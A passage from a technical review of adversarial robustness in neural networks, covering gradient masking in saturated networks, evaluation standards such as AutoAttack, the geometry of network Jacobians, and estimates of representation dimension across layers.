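To get usable gradients, Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain of the sigmoids, meaning that they multiplied h by a small constant before applying σ. They used this softened copy only to find the direction of the perturbation and tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. In the ReLU network the softmax was the saturated part, so they scaled down the activations of the last layer instead. Accuracy under attack fell as follows:

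| Saturated network in the re-test | Unaltered images | Standard FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The adversarial examples had existed all along. FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might have reduced the accuracies below 1.7% and 8.4%.

The re-test also has gaps. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and cautioned that their networks might differ from those of 2017. They do not state the perturbation limit, although their ordinary networks scored about as badly under FGSM as the original ones had. They did not measure the distance to the boundary, so the saturated networks might still have resisted somewhat smaller perturbations better than ordinary networks do. They also did not test the convolutional network or the attacks with Adam and L-BFGS.

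Their diagnosis extends to those longer attacks on the sigmoid network, since Adam and L-BFGS use gradients that pass through the same saturated units. It extends less directly to the ReLU network. When an attack targets a class to which the network gives almost no probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is close to −1, so a saturated softmax alone would not stop the attack. Inactive ReLU units might stop it by blocking the gradient, but nobody has shown that this happened.

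Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply to Brendel and Bethge, so the burden of proof remains on anyone who claims that the robustness was more than a numerical effect.

### How rescaling imitates the geometry

The two-class example from the previous section shows why an input can be unprotected even when the map is flat. The first class had probability sigmoid(w·x) with w = (3, 4), and the input (0.6, 0.8) lay at an l2 distance of 1 from the decision boundary. We now multiply w by 10.

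| | w = (3, 4) | w = (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at x | 5 | 50 |
| Top eigenvalue of the input metric at x | 0.166 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Top eigenvalue at the boundary | 6.25 | 625 |
| Distance from x to the boundary | 1 | 1 |

The classifier makes the same decisions as before, so both versions have the same adversarial examples. But the map at x is now flat to eighteen decimal places. Along a line that crosses the boundary at a right angle, the peak in the length element is ten times as high and a tenth as wide. The saturated network had the same kind of profile, flat with a sharp peak.

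The rescaling also disables the attack. The gradient of the loss at x is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the correct class. With the larger weights, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻²², so p rounds to 1 in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If the computer calculates 1 − p by subtraction, it gets zero, and FGSM leaves x unchanged. Dividing the logits by 10 restores the gradient, and a step slightly larger than 0.71 per entry then crosses the boundary.

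Nayebi and Ganguli overlook this effect when they set aside what they call an "irrelevant global scaling" of the logits. The scale does not change which class the network predicts, but it changes the Fisher metric and the length element. Their measurements therefore depend on a quantity that does not affect robust accuracy.

A saturated network differs from an ordinary network in more than the size of its logits, because the penalty also reshapes the hidden layers. The example shows that we cannot infer robustness from the size of the metric alone.

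Rescaling multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so it cannot explain why only one rose. Saturation might. The Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the units between them. If only one unit in some layer has a slope appreciably different from zero, the Jacobian is approximately rank one. The network would then be sensitive to a single direction at that point, which is enough for an attack.

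### What flatness would have to look like to guarantee robustness

Flatness can guarantee robustness if it extends far enough. The argument compares how far the output must move to change the prediction with how fast the output can move as the input changes.

The previous section placed the output distributions on part of a sphere by taking the square roots of the probabilities. The Fisher distance between two distributions is then twice the angle between them. If the predicted class has probability p₁ and another class has probability p₂, the Fisher distance to the nearest distribution in which these two tie is

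2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂) / √2)

For a network that is certain of its prediction, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and the distance to a tie with any other class is 2 arcsin(1/√2) = π/2, or about 1.57. A less certain network is closer to a tie. At p₁ = 0.993 and p₂ = 0.007, the distance is 1.41.

The top eigenvalue λ_max of the input metric limits the speed. A small input step of l2 length s moves the output by a Fisher length of at most s√λ_max. If √λ_max stays below some number L at every point of a path, a path of length d moves the output by at most L × d. To reach a tie from certainty, L × d must be at least π/2, so

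d ≥ (π/2) / L

The decision boundary is therefore at least (π/2)/L away from a confidently classified input if √λ_max stays below L at every input within that distance. The condition must hold throughout the region because the attacker can choose any path.

In the two-class example with w = (3, 4), √λ_max peaks at 2.5 at the boundary. The starting distance of 1.41 then gives a lower bound of 0.56 on the distance to the boundary. The bound is correct but cautious, since the true distance is 1. With w = (30, 40), √λ_max peaks at 25 and the bound shrinks to 0.063, although the boundary has not moved.

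The metric at x alone gives an unusable estimate of the distance to the boundary. √λ_max there is 0.41 for the smaller weights, which would put the boundary more than 3 units away, and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the larger weights, which would put it more than two billion units away. Flatness at the data points has no fixed relation to their distance from the boundary, because the metric can rise without limit a short distance from them.

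Any path from certainty to a tie has a Fisher length of at least π/2. For a boundary at a given distance, L is smallest when that length is spread evenly over the path. The saturated profile, with its long flat stretch followed by a sharp peak, concentrates the length in a narrow band, which raises L and weakens the bound's guarantee. The ordinary network's smoother profile is closer to even. A large L means only that this argument can't show that a network is robust, not that the network is fragile.

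The condition would be hard to meet for the attack in the 2017 experiment. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an l2 length of 7, so ruling out every such perturbation this way requires L to stay below about 0.22 throughout that distance. Two confidently classified images of different classes are at least π apart in Fisher distance, so L can stay that low along the whole line between them only if they are at least 14 apart in l2 distance.

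### What is left of the geometric observation

Brendel and Bethge did not compute the length element or the singular values of the Jacobian, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the geometric plots. If anything, their gradient measurements support the idea that saturated networks are flat at the data points, because the true gradients must have been tiny for the computer to round them to zero.

The inference from flatness to robustness failed, at least for the rebuilt networks. They were flat at almost every test image, yet nearly every test image had an adversarial example within the limit. The claim that a saturated network has one sensitive direction at a class change could well be true, but the evidence for it is an observation on four lines in one network.

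The near-zero slopes also matter for other measurements, such as estimates of how much information a layer keeps about its input. In each case, it helps to check whether a small value reflects what the network does to the input or only how saturated its units are.

### An old failure under a new name

The saturated networks failed in the same way as defensive distillation, whose failure Carlini and Wagner had described the year before in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Defensive distillation trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and then removed the division when the network was in use. Carlini and Wagner explained that the network compensates during training by making its logits about T times larger. On MNIST with T = 100, they found that the sum of absolute logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary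 network.

An existing attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of attempts against an ordinary network.

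The same pair measured the effect of scale in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and used an improved l2 attack to search for the nearest adversarial examples. The correlation between temperature and the average distance to those examples was −0.05. Higher temperatures made older attacks fail more often but did not move the decision boundary farther from the inputs.

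In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers avoided using the defended network's gradients by training a substitute network to imitate it, computing adversarial examples on the substitute and transferring them to the defended network. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled networks but succeeded through the substitute at every distillation temperature. They concluded that such defences flatten the output in small neighbourhoods of the training points and so protect only against infinitesimal changes. Flatness at a point differs from the bound above in the same way.

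Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, later cited the saturated sigmoid network as an example of gradient masking. They introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps toward the original, keeping the image misclassified. The attack found adversarial examples on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where FGSM had failed. Their typical distance from the original image was greater than for an ordinary network, by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues called the sizes fairly similar despite the CIFAR-10 gap. They did not run the attack on saturated networks, although it would have been the natural test for them.

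In a wider re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the claims of the other two, one of which was adversarial training with PGD.

They sort the causes into three groups. Gradients can be missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a derivative or is numerically unstable. Gradients can also be random because the defence changes the input or the network unpredictably, or they can vanish or explode in very long computations. The saturated networks fall under numerical instability. The remedy, which resembles the one Brendel and Bethge had used, is to run the original network forwards but replace the troublesome part with a smoother approximation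 when computing the gradient.

They also list five warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on distance does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not lead to more successes.

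The 30 million steps of Adam from a 3 towards a 7 are a clear example of the third sign, which was already visible in the original experiment, before anyone had rebuilt the networks.

Passing these checks does not prove that gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They presented a defence based on random noise that passed the test even though its robustness came mainly from obscured gradients.

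### What a credible test requires now

The usual starting point is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum for any new defence, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack. One of its versions of PGD replaces the cross-entropy with a loss designed to be immune to rescaling, the difference of logits ratio:

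DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it at −0.5, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.00005. If the two-class example had a third class, rescaling it would not make attacks based on this loss fail.

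Numerical errors are still a problem. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced overestimates of robustness to rounding and to numbers too small for the computer to store. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, which cancels any overall scale, and then multiply by a constant chosen to keep the error small. They report stronger attacks than with the cross-entropy or DLR losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

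Neither loss would necessarily expose weaknesses in a saturated sigmoid network. Both correct the scale of the logits, but the gradient still has to pass through the hidden sigmoids, and if their computed slopes are zero, changing the loss can't restore it. Square Attack, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack, might succeed, but a low score from one random search would be weak evidence either way. A fair test would need an attack designed for this defence, such as one that lowers the gain of the hidden units.

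Athalye and colleagues say every evaluation must include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it, within a stated limit and norm. They also recommend running many attacks and counting an image as robust only if none of them succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which adds that the attacks should differ in kind and that researchers should verify that each has converged.

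Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. A smooth curve that levels off may therefore show that the attack has converged, but it doesn't show how robust the network is.

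Established methods still produce misleading scores. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain settings. It also cites evidence of inflated scores for defences that clean the input with a generative model before classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy. One test simply plotted the loss around an input and revealed a surface full of spikes.

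By these standards, the saturated convolutional network's 98.45% is still untested. Testing it would mean rebuilding the network, running AutoAttack at several limits, adding an attack that works around the saturated units, and checking that accuracy falls to zero once the limit is large enough. MNIST is also an easy dataset, so a claim about deep networks in general would need the same result on at least CIFAR-10.

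## Where does a trained network stretch and shrink its input space?

In the saturated networks, Nayebi and Ganguli saw long flat regions between images and a sharp peak at each class change, with a single large singular value at the peak. To tell how much of this pattern comes from training, we need to know what a network with random weights does to its inputs before training.

### Ordered and chaotic random networks

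Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how deep networks with random weights distort their inputs. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below, and each bias from a normal distribution with variance σ_b². In a very wide layer, the summed inputs h to the units then also follow a normal distribution, so a few averages describe the whole layer. Physicists call this approach mean-field theory.

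One such average is q, the mean of h² over the units of a layer. It changes with depth according to

qₗ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ z)²] + σ_b²

where φ is the activation function, z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z. With tanh units, an S-shaped activation, q often settles at a fixed value q* within four layers, whatever the size of the input. The stretch factor is then

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

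On average, the next layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change to h by χ. Nearby inputs therefore converge as they pass through the layers if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase).

Larger weights increase χ through σ_w², but they also push units towards saturation, where the slope φ′ is small. Biases add to saturation without adding stretch. We can calculate both effects exactly for the activation φ(h) = erf(h/√2), which is similar to tanh, because E[φ²] = (2/π) arcsin(q/(1 + q)) and E[φ′²] = (2/π)/√(1 + 2q). The two networks below have equally large activations but are in different phases. The last two rows follow a circle of inputs through 20 layers.

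| | Ordered | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight variance σ_w² | 1.5 | 3 |
| Bias variance σ_b² | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed value q* | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch factor χ | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Length of the circle, relative to the start | 0.0026 | 2.66 |
| Full turns made by its tangent | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The length changes by a factor of √χ per layer. The curvature κ, scaled so that the width of the layers drops out, follows

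κₗ² = κₗ₋₁²/χ + 3χ₂/χ²

where χ₂ is the same average as χ but with the second derivative φ″ in place of φ′. The first term describes plain enlargement, since a circle twice as large has half the curvature. The second term is the new bending that the activation function adds at every layer. In the chaotic phase the two effects come into balance, so the curvature levels off while the length keeps growing, and the total turning of the curve grows exponentially with depth. In the ordered phase the circle shrinks towards a point and its total turning levels off. Poole and colleagues confirmed the formulas in simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer.

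They wanted to explain why deep networks can represent complicated functions, so they did not study robustness. Their stretch factor, χ, averages over random directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. For example, a layer of 100 units that leaves every length unchanged has χ = 1, and so does a layer that multiplies squared length by 100 in one direction and by 0 in all the others.

### A few large eigenvalues before any learning

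*Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) describes how unevenly a random network spreads its sensitivity over directions. The main results concern the metric on the weights, which has a few very large eigenvalues, while most are close to zero. The same calculation applies to a metric on inputs and hidden activations, which gives the squared change in the logits, averaged over many inputs.

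In a large random network where the number of input entries and the width of every hidden layer grow in proportion to M, the average eigenvalue of the metric on inputs falls as 1/M, but the largest stays roughly constant. Multiplying M by ten therefore increases the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average about tenfold.

A few large eigenvalues would be unsurprising at a single input, because the number of classes limits the rank of the metric. Averaging over many inputs removes that limit, so the averaged metric can have a few dominant eigenvalues only if different inputs share their sensitive directions. Suppose the gradients of one logit at 100 inputs all have squared length 1, and the dot product of any two is 0.5. The averaged metric for this logit then has an eigenvalue of (1 + 99 × 0.5)/100 = 0.505 along the average gradient. In the other 99 directions that the gradients span,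 the eigenvalue is (1 − 0.5)/100 = 0.005. If the gradients were all perpendicular, all 100 eigenvalues would be 0.01.

Karakida and colleagues show that the dot products are positive in wide random networks that have biases or whose activation function, like the ReLU, has a non-zero average over normally distributed inputs. This produces one outlier per logit. They found the predicted outliers in 100 random tanh networks with ten outputs. Adding a softmax spread them apart but did not remove them.

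An untrained network can therefore already be far more sensitive to a few directions than to the rest. A small number of large singular values is not evidence of learning, let alone robustness, unless the same network had more of them before training. Karakida and colleagues speculate that the top eigenvector may be related to adversarial attacks. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with random weights and random inputs, but real images have structure that random inputs lack.

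### Magnification near decision boundaries

Amari and Wu proposed in 1999 that support vector machines, which classify inputs by separating them in a space of features, would generalise better if their features were altered by hand to expand the space near the decision boundary. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues asked whether neural networks learn to expand this space without manual changes, using random networks as a baseline.

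They measured the volume element of the metric JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of a hidden layer's activations. Unlike the Fisher metric of the earlier sections, this metric leaves out the softmax. The Fisher metric has to be large somewhere between two confidently classified images of different classes, but JᵀJ is under no such constraint, because a hidden layer could stretch its inputs equally everywhere and leave the whole decision to the output layer.

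In an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer, the volume element provably depends only on the length of the input vector, not on its direction or class.

On a toy task, small sigmoid networks learned to separate points in a plane along a wavy line. Before training, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the line, but afterwards they lay close to it. The peaks followed the line roughly with 5 hidden units and closely with 250. In a network with three hidden layers, the contrast in volume element between the boundary and the rest of the plane increased from layer to layer.

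In a second toy task, the XOR function, widening the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units made the volume element increasingly symmetric around the origin, as in a random network. The networks still learned the task. Very wide networks can fit their training data with only tiny changes to each weight, which leaves the geometry of the hidden layer almost unchanged. So although networks often learn magnification, they can classify correctly without it.

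For images, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues computed the volume element along straight lines between two images and across triangles spanned by three. They used two main networks:

- On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units developed a bulge near the middle of each line, roughly where the predicted class changed. The volume element was also larger, on average, at ambiguous digits that a generative model had produced than at clean test digits. The digits were 0, 7 and 9.
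- On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-34, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections, which reached about 92% test accuracy. The volume element again tended to be largest near boundaries, and the contrast grew from the first block of layers to the last. They describe the CIFAR-10 pattern as less clear than the one on MNIST.

A blend of two photographs is not a natural image, so blending itself might have caused the expansion, but blends within a single class suggest that it did not. The volume element varied only slightly across blends of three correctly classified frog photographs. Across blends of three plane photographs, one of which the network misclassified as a ship, it rose near the boundary between the plane and ship predictions. The expansion thus follows the network's decision boundaries, whether or not they are correct.

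The pattern also appeared in a ResNet trained on unlabelled images with Barlow Twins, around the boundaries of a simple classifier fitted to the network's features. It did not appear clearly with SimCLR, another method that learns without labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect this is because SimCLR normalises its features, so Euclidean distance may be the wrong way to compare them.

During training, the eigenvalues and the volume element both fell at the three CIFAR-10 images whose spectra were plotted, and the eigenvalues also tended to become small on MNIST. This is local compression at the data points, although "magnify" can suggest that training makes networks more sensitive overall. The consistent increase was in the contrast between the boundary and the data.

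The size of the contrast is hard to interpret because very different sets of singular values can give the same volume element. For the last hidden layer of the ResNet, the volume element is a product of 512 singular values. It rises by a factor of 163 if every singular value rises by 1%, or if one becomes 163 times as large and the rest stay the same.

Measurements of curvature are even less reliable. In an earlier workshop paper, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan reported that training also reduces curvature along decision boundaries. They later found that numerical errors in their software had made it overestimate curvature, and they called those results unreliable. The errors did not affect the volume element, and the magnification result remains the main empirical claim in the final version, *How does training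 shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026).

### How the Jacobian changes during training

The volume element combines all directions into one number. Looking at the singular values one by one helps show which directions training stretches.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) derives a simple way the metric can change during training. It splits a hidden layer's weights into a part that responds to the one input direction that matters for the task and a part that responds only to perpendicular directions. The perpendicular part receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting values, while the other part grows throughout training. The metric therefore keeps its random starting form and gains a growing stretch along the useful direction. In this model, that direction increasingly dominates even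 though no direction shrinks.

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports the same kind of stretching in another small example, where a network trained to classify points on a circle stretched the circle around its class boundaries.

Depth can amplify differences in how much a network stretches each direction. If each of ten layers stretches one direction by a factor of 1.2 and shrinks another to 0.9 of its length, the network stretches the first by a factor of 6.2 and shrinks the second to 0.35 of its length. The ratio between the two grows from 1.3 to almost 18. This requires the layers to line up, so that each layer stretches the direction the previous one stretched. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) studies when this happens in simplified networks of finite depth. It also cites a 2019 study by Oymak and colleagues in which trained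 fully connected and convolutional networks often had a few large singular values and many small ones.

Experiments on convolutional networks by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, are consistent with this account. The researchers changed the training images slightly and measured how the decision boundaries shifted. The networks were highly invariant to features that did not help distinguish the classes. Small changes to the training images in some directions could also make a network suddenly invariant in perpendicular directions.

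The Fisher metric can change during training even if the Jacobian does not. Karakida and colleagues trained a very wide network on a two-class task and tracked the largest eigenvalue of two metrics on its weights, one with the softmax and one without. The eigenvalue stayed almost constant without the softmax but approached zero with it as the training loss fell, because the softmax adds the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which vanishes as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1. The input metric contains the same matrix, so it can also shrink at the training images.

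There is little published work of this kind on language models, and the studies below measure how one layer affects a later one, not the metric from inputs to output probabilities. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the Jacobian for a full sequence of text as too big to store, so it computes the Jacobian for one component of a layer at a time.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) comes closest to studying training. It computes Jacobians for each layer of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B) on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. For OLMo, it compares the untrained network with checkpoints at 471,000 and 1.41 million training steps. It concludes that training creates a bottleneck in the number of dimensions and makes the layers differ systematically in how non-normal their Jacobians are. A non-normal matrix has eigenvectors that are not perpendicular, so it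 can stretch some vectors by much more than its largest eigenvalue.

About 98% of the eigenvalues in all three models come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations. The paper takes this as a sign that trained transformers route information through rotating patterns, but the percentage alone is weak evidence for that. A random matrix with 4,096 rows, the size of a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are also complex.

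*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four trained models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It fits power laws to the singular values of 768 matrices per model, computed from prompts that include six languages and computer code. A power law describes a gradual decline without a gap, so it gives no natural cutoff for counting "sensitive directions", unlike the separate outliers in Karakida and colleagues' theory. Because the paper covers only trained models, we can't tell which part of the decline was there before training.

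### Does expansion near the boundary help or harm robustness?

Amari and Wu's reasoning suggests that expansion should help, because a classifier can separate two classes more easily when their features lie further apart. But expansion also means that a small change to an input near the boundary causes a large change in its features, which resembles adversarial vulnerability. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues raise the possibility that a network's geometry could fit the training data too closely and become overly sensitive. They also leave open whether expansion improves even ordinary accuracy.

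Both arguments are incomplete because an input's distance to the decision boundary depends on how far its features must move to reach the boundary, as well as how fast they move as the input changes. Expansion alone would bring the boundary closer, but training can also increase the distance the features must move, which the volume element does not measure.

The absolute size of the volume element is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can double the weights and biases that feed the last hidden layer and halve the weights that leave it. Every prediction stays the same, but with 512 hidden units the volume element becomes about 10¹⁵⁴ (2⁵¹²) times as large.

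This rescaling does not change the contrast between boundary and data, so the contrast is a better candidate, but it still has no fixed relation to robustness, for the same reason as in the two-class example with larger weights. Suppose the sign of a single hidden feature, tanh(kx), decides the class. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases the contrast between the boundary and an input at x = 0.5 from 1.3 to about 5,500, but the boundary stays at x = 0.

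Like the lines that Nayebi and Ganguli examined, the lines and triangles between images do not show where the nearest boundary is.

These measurements can show that training concentrates stretching around class boundaries, at least in the slices of input space that researchers have examined. We can't tell from them whether this makes a network more or less robust, because Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did not compare networks with different robust accuracy. The measurements do suggest a use for the geometry in defence, because limiting how far an attacker can move the features would protect any reasonable classifier built on them.

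A direct test has to include the distance to the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this distance in input space, and the boundary's curvature, for a range of architectures and training methods. They concluded that boundaries lie close to the images across large, continuous subspaces, so an attacker is not restricted to a few isolated directions. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Measuring the volume element in the same networks would show whether those with more magnification have closer boundaries.

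## Do deeper layers use fewer dimensions?

Nayebi and Ganguli called the representations of their saturated networks low dimensional but did not count the dimensions the activations occupy. Other researchers have counted them in ordinary networks, mostly image classifiers. Their answers depend on the measure, and the two main measures can give values that differ by a factor of ten or more for the same layer.

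### Two ways to count dimensions

The participation ratio counts the directions over which a layer's activations spread their variance. To compute it, collect the activations for a dataset and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is d if d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction has almost all the variance. For example, the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a variance of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so their participation ratio is (2 + 0.5)²/(2² + 0.5²), or about 1.47.

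Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the data. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with TwoNN, a method that uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as rᵈ. If the points are about equally dense out to r₂, the nearest neighbour could be anywhere in that ball, and the chance that it is closer than r₂/m is 1/mᵈ. Large ratios μ = r₂/r₁ are therefore common in low dimensions and rare in high ones. For N points the most likely dimension is

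d = N / Σ log μᵢ

Four points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 have ratios of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives an estimated dimension of 1.54. The true dimension is 1, but four points are far too few for an accurate estimate.

Bending a surface leaves the distances between close neighbours almost unchanged, but it spreads the variance over more directions. For example, suppose a curve in 100 dimensions has coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t. The number t fixes all 100 coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. As t runs from 0 to 2π, every coordinate has variance ½ and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 100. TwoNN gives about 1 only if the points are dense enough for each point's nearest neighbours to be the next ones along the curve. With a few dozen points, the estimate would be much higher because nearly all the distances would be similar.

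Real layers show the same kind of gap. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to account for 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. For artificial data with the same covariance but no other structure, TwoNN gave a far higher dimension, which kept growing as they added points. They concluded that the representations are low-dimensional but curved rather than flat.

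### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, two groups found that the estimated dimension rises and then falls with depth. Ansuini and colleagues studied 14 networks trained on ImageNet, estimating the dimension separately for each of seven image categories from 500 images per category. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily. Their estimator, TwoNN, tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the peak values are lower bounds.

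The dimension of the last hidden layer, estimated from about 2,000 images from all categories, ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. These layers had 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer errors on test images, and the correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94.

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) found a similar rise and fall in dimensionality in a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The dimensionality was on the order of ten, compared with thousands of units per layer. Doubling the layer width of the Fashion-MNIST network barely changed its dimensionality.

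Both groups checked how much of the pattern comes from training. In VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension was almost the same across layers, and training raised it in the middle layers and lowered it at the end. In Recanatesi and colleagues' untrained ResNet, the local dimension rose through almost all the layers. Training lowered it in the final layers of that network too, so the late fall is a more consistent effect of training than the rise in the middle layers.

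How dimension changes across layers also depends on the labels. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels. It fitted every training image, but the dimension of its representations grew in the second half of the network. When the same network was trained on the correct labels, the dimension fell steadily.

Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the fall in dimension to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight update from a small batch of examples. They model this as random noise of variance σ² in the weights that read out a hidden layer h. The noise adds an average of σ²‖h‖² to each output's squared error, so training favours short activation vectors. Components of h that the readout doesn't use increase this penalty without improving the predictions. Training removes all of them in a linear network, but a ReLU network may have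 to keep some because its activations cannot be negative. When the researchers injected extra noise into the weights of a seven-layer ReLU network, the dimension fell more steeply with depth, as their model predicts.

### What the nearest-neighbour estimates measure

The early rise can't be an increase in true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any network whose layers are Lipschitz, meaning that each layer stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Linear layers, convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and the usual normalisation layers all qualify.

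If the data have dimension d near a point, the share of data within a distance r of that point falls as rᵈ when r shrinks towards zero. A layer with Lipschitz constant L moves everything within r of an input to within Lr of its output. The ball of radius Lr around the output therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball, so its share cannot shrink faster than rᵈ. This means the dimension of the data near the output is at most d.

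A finite sample can still make the estimated dimension rise. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes the measured dimension drop to one. Suppose 100 points lie on a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are about 10 units apart, so the width hardly affects their distances, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the estimate rises to about 2, even though the strip was already two-dimensional and the layer did not stretch it in any direction.

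Ansuini and colleagues produced an early rise in dimension by altering the MNIST images. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel, which stretched the dataset along a single direction and lowered its estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension of its representations rose in the early layers before falling. With the original images, there was no early rise. An early rise may therefore mean that the first layers remove large variations, such as brightness, that are irrelevant to the class.

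Schulte and Rügamer also measured three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using each layer's activations at the last token of each of 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers of all three, even though all layers within a model have the same width. The true dimension is zero in every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, and isolated points have dimension zero however many there are.

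The estimates rose because the nearest and farther neighbours moved away from each point by similar amounts, which pushed the distance ratios towards 1. If neighbours at distances 1 and 2 move to 11 and 12, the ratio drops from 2 to 1.09, and a dimension estimated from these ratios becomes eight times as large. The activation vectors also grew longer with depth, but this alone cannot explain the rise, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged.

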